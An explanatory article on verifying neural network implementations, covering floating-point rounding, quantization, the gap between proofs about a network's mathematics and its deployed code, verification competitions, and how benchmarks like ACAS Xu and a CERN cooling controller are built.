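# Building industrially representative benchmarks for verifying neural network implementations

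## What does it mean to verify a neural network implementation?

Neural network verification uses automated mathematical proof to show that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given range, not only on the inputs somebody has tested. Engineers who want to put networks into aircraft, cars and robots are interested in this broader coverage because certification in those fields calls for stronger evidence than a good test score.

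Most work on neural network verification treats the network as a mathematical function. An aircraft or a car, however, carries a program that computes this function on a particular processor with limited-precision numbers, and that depends on libraries and a compiler. This program is the network's *implementation*. Verifying it means proving that the program itself meets the requirement, since a proof about the function does not automatically apply to the program. Developers compare verification tools on benchmarks, which are shared collections of such proof problems. A benchmark's value depends a good deal on how closely its problems resemble the ones that companies have.

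### Networks and properties

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns another list, such as one score per possible label. It is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before:

f(x) = ℓₖ(… ℓ₂(ℓ₁(x)) …)

A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result (Ax + b). The next layer usually applies an activation function, a fixed curve such as max(0, x), to each number separately. Training sets the weights, and verification starts after training, when the weights are fixed.

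A *property* is a statement that every input meeting a precondition gives an output meeting a postcondition. The best-known example is local robustness. Take an image c that the network classifies correctly and a small distance ε. The property holds if every image within ε of c receives the same label as c:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c)

Here, argmax returns the label with the highest score. The property is local because it covers only inputs near one image, so a hundred images give a hundred separate properties.

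Other properties come from the engineering of a product. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The engineers who designed the system formulated nine properties, one of which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a numerical example for a network that acts as a car's adaptive cruise control. If the car's speed is between 0 and 50, the relative speed of the car ahead is between −50 and 50, and the gap is between 0 and 150, then the acceleration the network suggests must be between −3 and 1.

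A tool that checks such a property looks for a *counterexample*, a concrete input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition. Its *verdict* is "unsafe" if it finds one, "safe" if it proves that none exists, and "inconclusive" if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. Tools sometimes run out of time because the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows very rapidly with the number of neurons. A test problem, or *instance*, therefore consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

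A tool is *sound* if everything it declares safe is safe. This definition leaves open whether "safe" applies to the mathematical function or to the program that implements it.

### One function, many programs

Over the real numbers, f has one value for each input. Digital hardware cannot store most real numbers exactly, so the processor rounds the result of each operation to a number it can store. The mainstream machine-learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, which carry about seven significant decimal digits, and some accelerators use 16 or even 8 bits. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so two programs that add the same terms in a different order can return different outputs for the same network.

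What "the implementation" of a neural network means depends on how much detail an engineer specifies. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguishes four levels of description. The first contains only mathematical notation. The second adds the number format and what happens when a result overflows it. The third fixes the order of every elementary operation and the formula that approximates functions such as the exponential. The fourth assigns operations to hardware, which determines the rounding rule, whether the processor fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, and whether an intermediate result stays in a wide register or returns to memory in a narrower format. Two programs can match at one level and still produce different numbers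 because they differ at the next.

In a large network, these discrepancies can add up and invalidate a safety proof. A single activation function is enough to show how this happens.

### A worked example: SoftSign

SoftSign is the function x/(1 + |x|), which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. Over the reals it never decreases. For positive x it equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), which increases with x, and the negative half is the same curve rotated 180° about the origin.

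*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version does decrease in places. For example, its output is smaller for 15.00000286 than for 15.0. For 15.0, every step is exact: 15 + 1 = 16, and 15/16 = 0.9375. For 15.00000286, the program cannot store the exact sum, 16.00000286. The storable numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the sum falls exactly halfway between two of them. The standard rule for ties rounds it up to about 16.0000038. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient slightly too small. After one more rounding, the result is about 0.93749994, which is below 0.9375, whereas the true value is about 0.93750001.

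The property "SoftSign never decreases" fits into a few lines of C, adapted here from a file in the benchmark that Manino and colleagues built:

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <math.h>

float softsign(float x) {
    return x / (1.0f + fabsf(x));
}

int main(void) {
    float a, b;   /* stand for any two values */
    if (isfinite(a) && isfinite(b) && a <= b)
        assert(softsign(a) <= softsign(b));
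    return 0;
}
```

The `if` line is the precondition and the `assert` line is the postcondition. A tool that checks this program should return "unsafe", with a = 15.0 and b = 15.00000286102294921875 as one possible counterexample. "Inconclusive" would be unhelpful but not wrong. "Safe" is the correct verdict on the mathematical function but would be wrong here, so a tool that returned it could be sound for the function but would be unsound for the implementation.

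A dip of 0.00000006 is harmless by itself, but it shows that even a tiny numerical difference can make a theorem about the function false for the program. The example also depends on the processor. One that keeps the intermediate sum in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits only at the end returns 0.9375 for both inputs, so this particular counterexample disappears.

### Two kinds of verifier

A *neural network verifier* reads a file containing the trained network and a file containing the property to check. The most effective verifiers compute bounds, layer by layer, that enclose every output the network can produce from inputs that meet the precondition. If the bounds satisfy the postcondition, the property holds. If they are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the computation on each, which is called branch and bound. According to Manino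 and colleagues, this approach works for robustness properties on networks with more than a million neurons.

Many of these tools treat the network as a function on the real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) calls it well known that they are therefore not sound for the floating-point arithmetic in which the network runs. Such tools can miss a violation caused only by rounding. They also cannot find ordinary programming errors, such as a read past the end of an array, because they do not take the code as input.

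There are exceptions, but their claims need careful reading. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, state that it keeps "floating-point soundness" on ordinary processors. That phrase can refer to rounding in the tool's own calculations or in the network being verified, and only the second bears on the implementation. A "safe" verdict may also be unsound even for the mathematical function. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs, and its developer describes the resulting "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

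A *software verifier* takes in a program and a property of it, often written as an assertion like the one above. Well-known examples are CBMC, ESBMC and CPAchecker. These tools were developed before anyone used them on neural networks, and they are usually applied to software such as device drivers and operating-system utilities. They follow the arithmetic of the program's actual number types, so they can detect the SoftSign dip, and they can also check for memory errors.

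Software verifiers also make assumptions about how memory behaves and what external libraries compute. The assumptions about libraries are a problem for neural networks because activation functions often call the C mathematical library, and the exact results of functions such as the exponential vary between versions of that library. A software verifier can therefore prove a program safe with one library when the product ships with another. It can also miss errors that arise when the compiler or processor departs from the assumed rules. Compared with neural network verifiers, software verifiers can only handle much smaller networks, and they time out more often.

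### What the files record

Neural network verifiers mostly read ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange format. An ONNX file contains a graph whose nodes are operators, such as convolution or addition, along with the weights, the types and shapes of inputs and outputs, and the version of the operator set that defines those operators. The ONNX specification deliberately does not prescribe how to run the model, so an implementation can be an interpreter, generated source code or hardware. In Valot and colleagues' terms, the file specifies the mathematics and the number formats but leaves most other details of the implementation open.

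Even the mathematical definitions of operators are incomplete. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation of the convolution operator contained no formula for it, and that other entries referred readers to outside libraries for details. A working group has been developing a stricter, safety-related profile of ONNX since 2024. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) presented the group's first results, but Roy and colleagues report that the group has announced no release date.

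The property goes into a separate file, in a format called VNN-LIB. Its authors built it on an existing language for logical formulas, and it has one feature that confuses newcomers: the file describes a counterexample, not the desired behaviour. In version 2.0 of the format, the core of the cruise-control property looks like this:

```
(declare-network acc
  (declare-input  X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

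(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0)   (<= X[0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -50.0) (<= X[1] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0)   (<= X[2] 150.0)))
(assert (or  (< Y[0] -3.0)   (> Y[0] 1.0)))
```

The last line negates the postcondition. If no input satisfies all four assertions, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds. If some input does, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and that input is a counterexample.

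Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no way to state which kind of number a tool should assume. Version 2.0 requires every query to specify one.Lists of possible types include `real`, which explicitly allows the tool to ignore rounding, on the understanding that the verdict may not hold for the running network. With `float32`, the query is about 32-bit arithmetic instead. Even then, the order of the additions inside an operator is not specified, because the query takes its meaning from ONNX, which has no formal semantics.

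A benchmark made of ONNX and VNN-LIB files is a *model-level* benchmark. One that supplies the network as source code, such as the SoftSign program, is a *code-level* benchmark, and verifying it tells us far more about the implementation.

### The two competitions

Each kind of tool has an annual competition. VNN-COMP, the one for neural network verifiers, has run since 2020. Anyone may propose a benchmark, and the teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in the final ranking and 25 benchmarks. A year later, there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

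SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, is older and much larger than VNN-COMP, and neural networks are a small part of it. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* groups the neural network programs with other floating-point problems, and the property to check in all of them is that the program never calls a function named `reach_error`. The 2026 figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and from Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*.

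| | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP 2026 (C programs) |
|---|---|---|
| An instance contains | ONNX network, VNN-LIB property, time limit | program, property, expected verdict |
| Words for safe / unsafe / inconclusive | unsat / sat / unknown | True / False / Unknown |
| Size | 13 tools, 3,618 instances | 61 tools, 36,402 instances |
| Time limit | set by the proposer; by rule, 6 hours in total per benchmark | 15 minutes of processor time per instance |
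| Correct verdict | 10 points | 2 points for safe, 1 for unsafe |
| Wrong verdict | −150 points | −32 for a wrong proof, −16 for a false alarm |

Both scoring schemes penalize errors heavily. One wrong verdict in VNN-COMP cancels fifteen correct ones, and one wrong proof in SV-COMP cancels sixteen correct proofs, so guessing lowers a tool's expected score in either competition. The competitions differ in how they establish the correct verdict, or *ground truth*. SV-COMP assigns every program an expected verdict in advance. In VNN-COMP, the correct verdict is generally not known beforehand, and when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that passes a check.

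### What a benchmark is for

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks, for two purposes. The first was to measure how well verification tools perform, which requires reliable ground truth and a balanced mix of verdicts. With 450 safe programs and 462 unsafe ones, a tool that always answers "safe" is wrong about half the time. The problems must also be of the right difficulty, because a benchmark that every tool solves can't be used to compare them. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple verifier in VNN-COMP 2026 partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy in this way.

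The second purpose was to steer research. Developers improve whatever raises their score, and a benchmark with many small steps in difficulty rewards modest progress as well as breakthroughs. If the problems are badly chosen, developers build tools that excel at problems no company has. Beyer and Strejček list faster transfer to industrial practice among the aims of SV-COMP, and describe including more industrial problems as a long-term goal of its community. A benchmark is *industrially representative* when its networks, properties and code are similar enough to what companies deploy that a tool's results on the benchmark are a fair guide to its results on their products.

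## Why can a network proved safe still fail once deployed?

The program in a product returns slightly different numbers from the function f, and it can violate a property proved of f whenever the difference exceeds the margin by which f satisfies that property. For a classifier, the margin is how far the highest score exceeds the second highest. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between the network that a tool verifies and the program that runs the *implementation gap*. It comes partly from computer arithmetic and partly from the other changes engineers make to a network before deploying it.

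### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can therefore represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only every second one just above that. Now compute this sum from left to right:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two storable numbers, and the processor rounds it down to 2²⁴. The result is 1 if the program subtracts before adding, or if it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant binary digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums of this kind to show that both the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations can change a result.

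Networks rarely contain a sum as lopsided as this one, but they add up a great many terms. A neuron that reads an image of 28 × 28 pixels adds 784 products. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound on the resulting error. If u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, then a sum of n products, added in any order, differs from its true value by at most

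((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

leaving aside overflow and numbers extremely close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, and for 784 products the factor in front is about 0.00005. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the factor is about 0.47. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel. However, the bound is relative to the absolute values. When large positive and negative products cancel each other, the small number that remains can carry a large relative error.

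### What varies from one machine to another

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured these differences on ordinary hardware. They ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, all with the same version of the TensorFlow library. The same network, given the same input, produced up to 26 different outputs across these configurations.

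On conventional processors, outputs differed mainly because the instructions that handle several numbers at once varied in width. A processor that adds eight numbers at a time groups the terms differently from one that adds sixteen. The number of cores also mattered, because the program splits the work among them. More cores sometimes reduced the differences between machines, because the pieces became too small for the widest instructions. Across nine processor families, the number of distinct outputs fell from five with two cores to three with sixteen.

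On a graphics processor (GPU), a network's output can also vary between runs. GPU libraries contain several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in image networks. One is a plain loop, others rearrange the data into a matrix multiplication, and the Winograd and Fourier methods transform the data first to save multiplications. They all compute the same function over the real numbers but round differently. TensorFlow times the candidates just before the first run and picks the fastest, so the choice can depend on what else the machine is doing. In 33 runs of one network on one input, a single Nvidia P100 used six sequences of algorithms and returned four different outputs.

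Similar choices arise elsewhere in the software. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) report small differences between the matrix libraries of Intel, Nvidia and Apple in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*. A framework may fuse a convolution with the normalization layer that follows it, which changes the weights the program multiplies by. Code for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, often shifts all the scores by a constant to avoid overflow. The shift has no effect in exact arithmetic, but it changes the rounding. The C math library and the compiler also introduce variations.

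Quantization makes a much bigger change. To save memory and energy, engineers often replace the weights and intermediate values with small integers. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual scheme, in which the program stores an integer V_int and interprets it as

s · (V_int − z),

where s is a scale factor and z an offset. With s = 0.01 and z = 0, a weight of 0.2374 becomes the integer 24, which stands for 0.24. The error of 0.0026 is more than 300,000 times the largest rounding error in a 32-bit number of that size. A quantized network is in effect a different network, and a proof about the original covers it only if somebody also bounds the distance between the two.

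The network is also part of a larger program. Other code normalizes and resizes the camera image before it reaches the network, then turns the network's output scores into a decision. A proof about f doesn't cover this code. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Cidon and colleagues, who found a 6% difference in accuracy when they considered the whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

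Finally, ordinary bugs can make a deployed network fail. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of deep-learning frameworks for cars, traces inconsistent outputs to imprecise quantization and to parameters that no longer match after conversion from another framework. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 silent errors in software that serves language models. About 19% were purely numerical, and the rest came from faults in the framework, the model code or the low-level routines. This suggests that a tool that models rounding perfectly but doesn't check the code would miss most errors. However, the sample contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and a language-model server is a far larger program than a network in a brake controller.

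### Running code that contradicts a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can make a verifier's verdict wrong. They used MIPVerify, which is designed to either prove a property or find a counterexample, given enough time. Their networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just returned "safe", then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that the running code would label differently.

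They did this for 32 images from each data set and five implementations of convolution, all available in PyTorch, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method on a GPU failed in 32 of its 64 cases, whereas matrix multiplication on the same GPU failed in 8. So a "safe" verdict could be wrong for one implementation even when the search found no counterexample for another implementation of the same network.

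The experiment deliberately tested the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often proofs fail in practice. Looser bounds give a verifier some protection against such failures. CROWN, which computes such bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN return wrong verdicts on a network they designed for the purpose. They also warn against verifying a distance of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999, because such a small margin is not guaranteed to be enough.

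### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues formalized this observation by distinguishing the theoretical network f(x; θ), with weights θ, from the deployed network r(x; θ, E). The environment E includes the number format, the hardware, the software optimizations, the order of operations and any randomness. If the same input can give several outputs, as on the P100, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that can occur.

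For robustness, they rewrite the network so that its outputs are the leads of the correct label over each of the other labels. If D is the region of inputs around the image, there are now two statements that a tool might try to prove:

- theoretical: for every x in D, f(x; θ) ≥ 0
- deployed: for every x in D that the number format can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if the theoretical statement is true whenever the verifier returns "safe", and *practically sound* if the deployed statement is.

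Many developers already protect their verifiers against rounding errors in the verifiers' own calculations. They usually use interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower bound of each result down and the upper bound up. The deployed program can still compute a value outside that interval.

Suppose a program adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Neither sum needs rounding, so the verifier's interval contains only 16,777,218. A program that starts with the large number loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had followed the program's order, its interval would have run from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 and contained both results.

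Szász and colleagues prove the general version for sums. Interval bounds always contain the exact real value. They also contain the deployed value if the program adds the terms in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the environment allows every order, however, the interval can miss a possible output for some inputs and verifier orders. Sorting the terms by size doesn't reliably find the smallest possible result, and the researchers suspect, but have not proved, that finding the most extreme order is NP-hard. Their results also apply to verifiers that use more complex shapes than intervals, such as zonotopes and polyhedra.

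They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (on three setups), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. None of the ten configurations was practically sound on networks designed to change their behaviour with the precision or the order of operations.

DeepPoly and DeepZ are awkward cases, because their developers had claimed soundness under floating-point arithmetic, and Murray still counts both as sound for a network's floating-point execution. Such a claim depends on which precisions and orders of operation it covers. Jia and Rinard had already asked developers of such verifiers to state what they require of the implementation.

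Running the verifier in exact arithmetic makes its result for the theoretical network more reliable, but does not establish whether the deployed implementation is safe.

### Are the errors too small to matter?

For natural inputs to an image classifier, most of these differences are around the seventh decimal place, and Schlögl and colleagues report that they rarely change the label. In an example from their slides, two Intel processors label a picture a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives the same label with a confidence of 0.98742346. The AMD processor switches to "coat" only for a borderline picture, to which the Intel processors give a confidence of 0.50000011.

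Murray searched harder for a failure in three ordinary image classifiers, using a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been formally proved correct. Around every test image certified at the usual distance, he looked for another image that the 32-bit program would label differently, and found none. Counterexamples existed only at distances between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are of no practical interest. This is weaker evidence than a proof, but the search covered the complete test sets.

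But the certificates held up because the rounding errors in those networks happened to be tiny, which the certifier never checks. When Murray let an adversary choose the weights, the certifier issued false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances. Lower precision also makes the problem worse. With 16-bit numbers, the same kind of search found counterexamples for ordinary networks at distances of about 0.0004 to 0.009. Some properties have no margin for error, such as "SoftSign never decreases", which even the slightest dip violates.

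Deployment can also change the outputs of larger models. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 48,622 medical exam questions to a language model with 7 billion parameters, once in a standard setup and once with the model split across two GPUs. The weights, prompts and settings were the same, but the outputs differed for 25.5% of the questions, and for 45.8% of those in another medical set. These figures don't measure mistakes, since either output might have been the correct one. Language models are also particularly sensitive to such changes because they produce text piece by piece, and one changed piece affects all that follow. Still, validating the model in the standard setup would not have shown that the two-GPU version behaved the same way.

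A more basic problem with replying that "it rarely happens" is that this is a statistical argument, which ordinary testing can already provide. A proof over the real numbers is decent evidence about a 32-bit classifier with comfortable margins, but much weaker evidence about a low-precision network or an input close to a decision boundary.

### Bounding the error

One way to recover the guarantee is to calculate how large the rounding error can get and subtract it from the margin. Murray's certifier does this. A real-arithmetic certifier of the same type accepts an input x if the margin m(x) is greater than L · ε, where ε is the permitted distance and L limits how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. Murray requires instead that

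m̂(x) − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here, m̂(x) is the margin that the floating-point program computes, E₁ bounds its rounding error at x, and E₂ bounds the error at every other input within ε. The bounds hold for any order of addition, so the certificate does not depend on the number of cores or the instruction width. Murray can tighten the bounds by comparing the 32-bit run with a 64-bit run of the same network. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray certified.

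| Data set | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

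The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large relative to ε. The EMNIST-ByClass network loses little, even though it has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network. The method certifies nothing with 16-bit arithmetic, and it covers only fairly simple networks. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work, although all three are common in industrial products.

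Using fixed-point arithmetic instead makes the program easier to analyse. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point number with b bits as a fraction n/2ᶠ, where n is a whole number from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. With b = 8 and f = 4, the numbers run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. The step is the same everywhere, whereas floating-point numbers get further apart as they grow. Sums are exact as long as they stay in range, so their order doesn't matter. Products need rounding, but rounding to the nearest step adds an error of at most half a step.

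Szász and colleagues therefore mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practically sound verification. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting a network to fixed-point integers eliminated all deviations between machines.

The order of operations can also change the result in integer arithmetic, because many programs clip values that leave the permitted range. With 8-bit integers clipped at 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Accelerators may also differ in how they handle integers. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an article about Android's interface for neural network hardware, points out that replaying a car's decisions exactly would require engineers to keep track of every hardware driver version.

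Verifying the integer network also needs methods that mainstream verifiers don't use, such as solvers that work on individual bits. Alternatively, an engineer can keep the proof about the original network and bound the effect of quantization separately. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* develops such bounds, which the engineer could subtract from the margin, as Murray does with rounding.

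### What a benchmark has to fix

All of this affects anyone who builds a benchmark for implementations. If an instance leaves open a choice that can alter the output, "safe" may be correct for one program and wrong for another. A counterexample may likewise fail on a different machine, which has already happened in VNN-COMP. For "the implementation" to have one meaning, the benchmark has to specify:

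- the number format of the inputs, weights and intermediate results, including the running totals inside a sum
- the rules for rounding, for overflow and for numbers very close to zero, which some libraries replace with zero
- the order of every sum, including how the program divides it among wide instructions, cores and devices
- the algorithm behind each operator, such as direct or Winograd convolution, and the exact formula for functions like softmax
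- any fusion of layers, or of a multiplication with an addition
- the mathematical library and its version
- the compiler with its settings, and the processor with its drivers
- for a quantized network, the scales and offsets, the rounding after each multiplication, and whether results clip or wrap around at the end of the range
- the processing before and after the network, and which inputs can actually occur, for example only images with 8-bit pixels

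A detail can also be left open on purpose in a benchmark, such as the order of additions. The network then counts as safe only if it is safe for every allowed choice, and a tool must cover all of those choices before it reports "safe".

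## How is a benchmark built from a real application?

To turn a real application into a benchmark, somebody has to:

1. choose a function that a network performs in the application
2. obtain a trained network
3. derive properties from the requirements on the system
4. bound the inputs for which each property has to hold
5. simplify whatever the tools cannot read
6. set time limits
7. publish the files

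Every step in building a benchmark from a real application can make it less like that application. Four well-documented cases show how: an aircraft collision avoidance system (ACAS Xu), a collection of networks for databases and other computer systems (NN4SysBench), a predictor for electric power grids (ml4acopf), and a cooling-tower controller at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

### The function and the network

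A company can supply a network, as Collins Aerospace did for VNN-COMP, but none of these four cases started from a network in a finished product.

ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to help an unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft. Its designers compute the best advisory for each situation in advance and store the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype in which 45 networks replace the table and need less than 3 MB.

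Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its inputs are the other five quantities: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second and a weak one by 1.5. Every network has a total of 300 neurons in six hidden layers, all with the ReLU activation function, max(0, x).

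The CERN network also imitates a larger controller. The cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider need a controller that keeps the water temperature within strict limits and uses as little energy as possible. Model predictive control does this well by predicting how the towers will behave and solving an optimization problem at every step. However, it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs much industrial equipment, can easily provide. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that approximates this controller. The network has only four hidden layers of eight neurons, and it selects one of three operating modes and a fan speed from three temperatures. It was a preliminary version, and *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks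 at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) emphasizes that CERN had not deployed it.

In ml4acopf, the network replaces an optimizer. Grid operators must decide how much power each generator should produce to meet demand without overloading any line, a problem called AC optimal power flow. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory trained networks to predict the solution from the demand.

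*NN4SysBench* covers six applications in which a neural network replaces a conventional component of a computer system. To build it, Lin, He and colleagues looked for highly cited work with open source code, preferably in applications that others had already tried to verify, and then retrained the networks themselves. They warn that a violation in a retrained network does not necessarily mean that the original is unsafe. A proof about a retrained network also doesn't cover the original weights.

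### From requirements to properties

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) describes how three specialists specify the requirements for a control system. A safety engineer analyses the risks and writes high-level requirements. A control engineer makes them concrete, for example by naming the temperature bounds the system must respect. An expert in formal methods then writes a formula that a tool can read. The three often misunderstand each other because their fields use different language, and they usually have to go through the process several times.

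The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count. Property 3 states in words that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues translate the precondition into limits on the five inputs. Some of these limits have only one side, and the general input ranges that MathWorks, the company behind the MATLAB software, lists for these networks supply the other:

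| Phrase | Inequality |
|---|---|
| the intruder is close | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 (distance in feet) |
| it is directly ahead | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 (angle in radians, 0 is straight ahead) |
| it is flying towards the aircraft | 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π (relative heading, π is exactly opposite) |
| both are fast | 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 (feet per second) |

Since the lowest score wins, the postcondition is that at least one other advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict":

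y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so it contains the opposite: y_COC is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

The inequalities for property 3 cover far fewer encounters than the sentence describes. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. A proof of the property does not cover the same encounter at 3,000 feet, where a correct advisory would be more useful. The heading condition also excludes some nearly head-on encounters. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder flying almost exactly head-on can have a heading just below π or just above −π, and the property includes only those just below π.

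Lin and colleagues had no safety engineers to ask, so they wrote their properties from their own understanding of each system and from earlier verification work. Many of the properties limit the error of a prediction. For instance, one network replaces a database index by taking a key and predicting where the record is stored. The property requires that, for every key in a given interval, the predicted position falls within a given range, so that the database can find the record by searching nearby.

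Other properties require monotonicity. If a query asks for a wider range of years, the network that estimates how many rows it will return must not give a smaller number. In general, for any two inputs x₀ and x₁ in the permitted region,

x₀[i] ≥ x₁[i] for every i implies f(x₀)[j] ≥ f(x₁)[j],

where j is the output of interest. Local robustness compares every input with one fixed image, but here both inputs vary. Lin and colleagues describe many of their properties as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". A violation may therefore mean slower queries and not a failure.

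The team at CERN checked six kinds of property. Two of them concern whether the controller can ever reach a given mode or fan speed, because a mode that it never selects probably indicates a design error. The engineers assert that the controller never selects the mode, then use the tool to check that assertion. An "unsafe" verdict means that the controller can select the mode, so it is the desired result here, which a simple count of verdicts would not show.

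The CERN paper also shows how easily a property can be mistranslated into an assertion. As described in words, its monotonicity property requires the controller to stay in ventilation mode if all temperatures rise. But the printed assertion checks that the controller is in mode 2 (ventilation) whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees. This covers only the region above one reference point and doesn't compare two arbitrary inputs. Another property requires the fan to run at 60% to 100% of its speed in ventilation mode. Its printed assertion lacks the NOT that all the others have, so it requires the forbidden combination instead of excluding it. It also numbers ventilation mode 0 instead of 2.

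These may be misprints. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed a counterexample to the fan-speed property in a Siemens simulator and confirmed that it was real. Still, a verifier can't detect a misprint, because it checks only the formula it is given.

### The operating range

The precondition determines how much of the application a proof covers. Property 7 of ACAS Xu covers all distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles and all speeds, and requires that the network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It was the only property for which Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, returned no verdict. Narrower input ranges are easier to verify but leave more situations unchecked.

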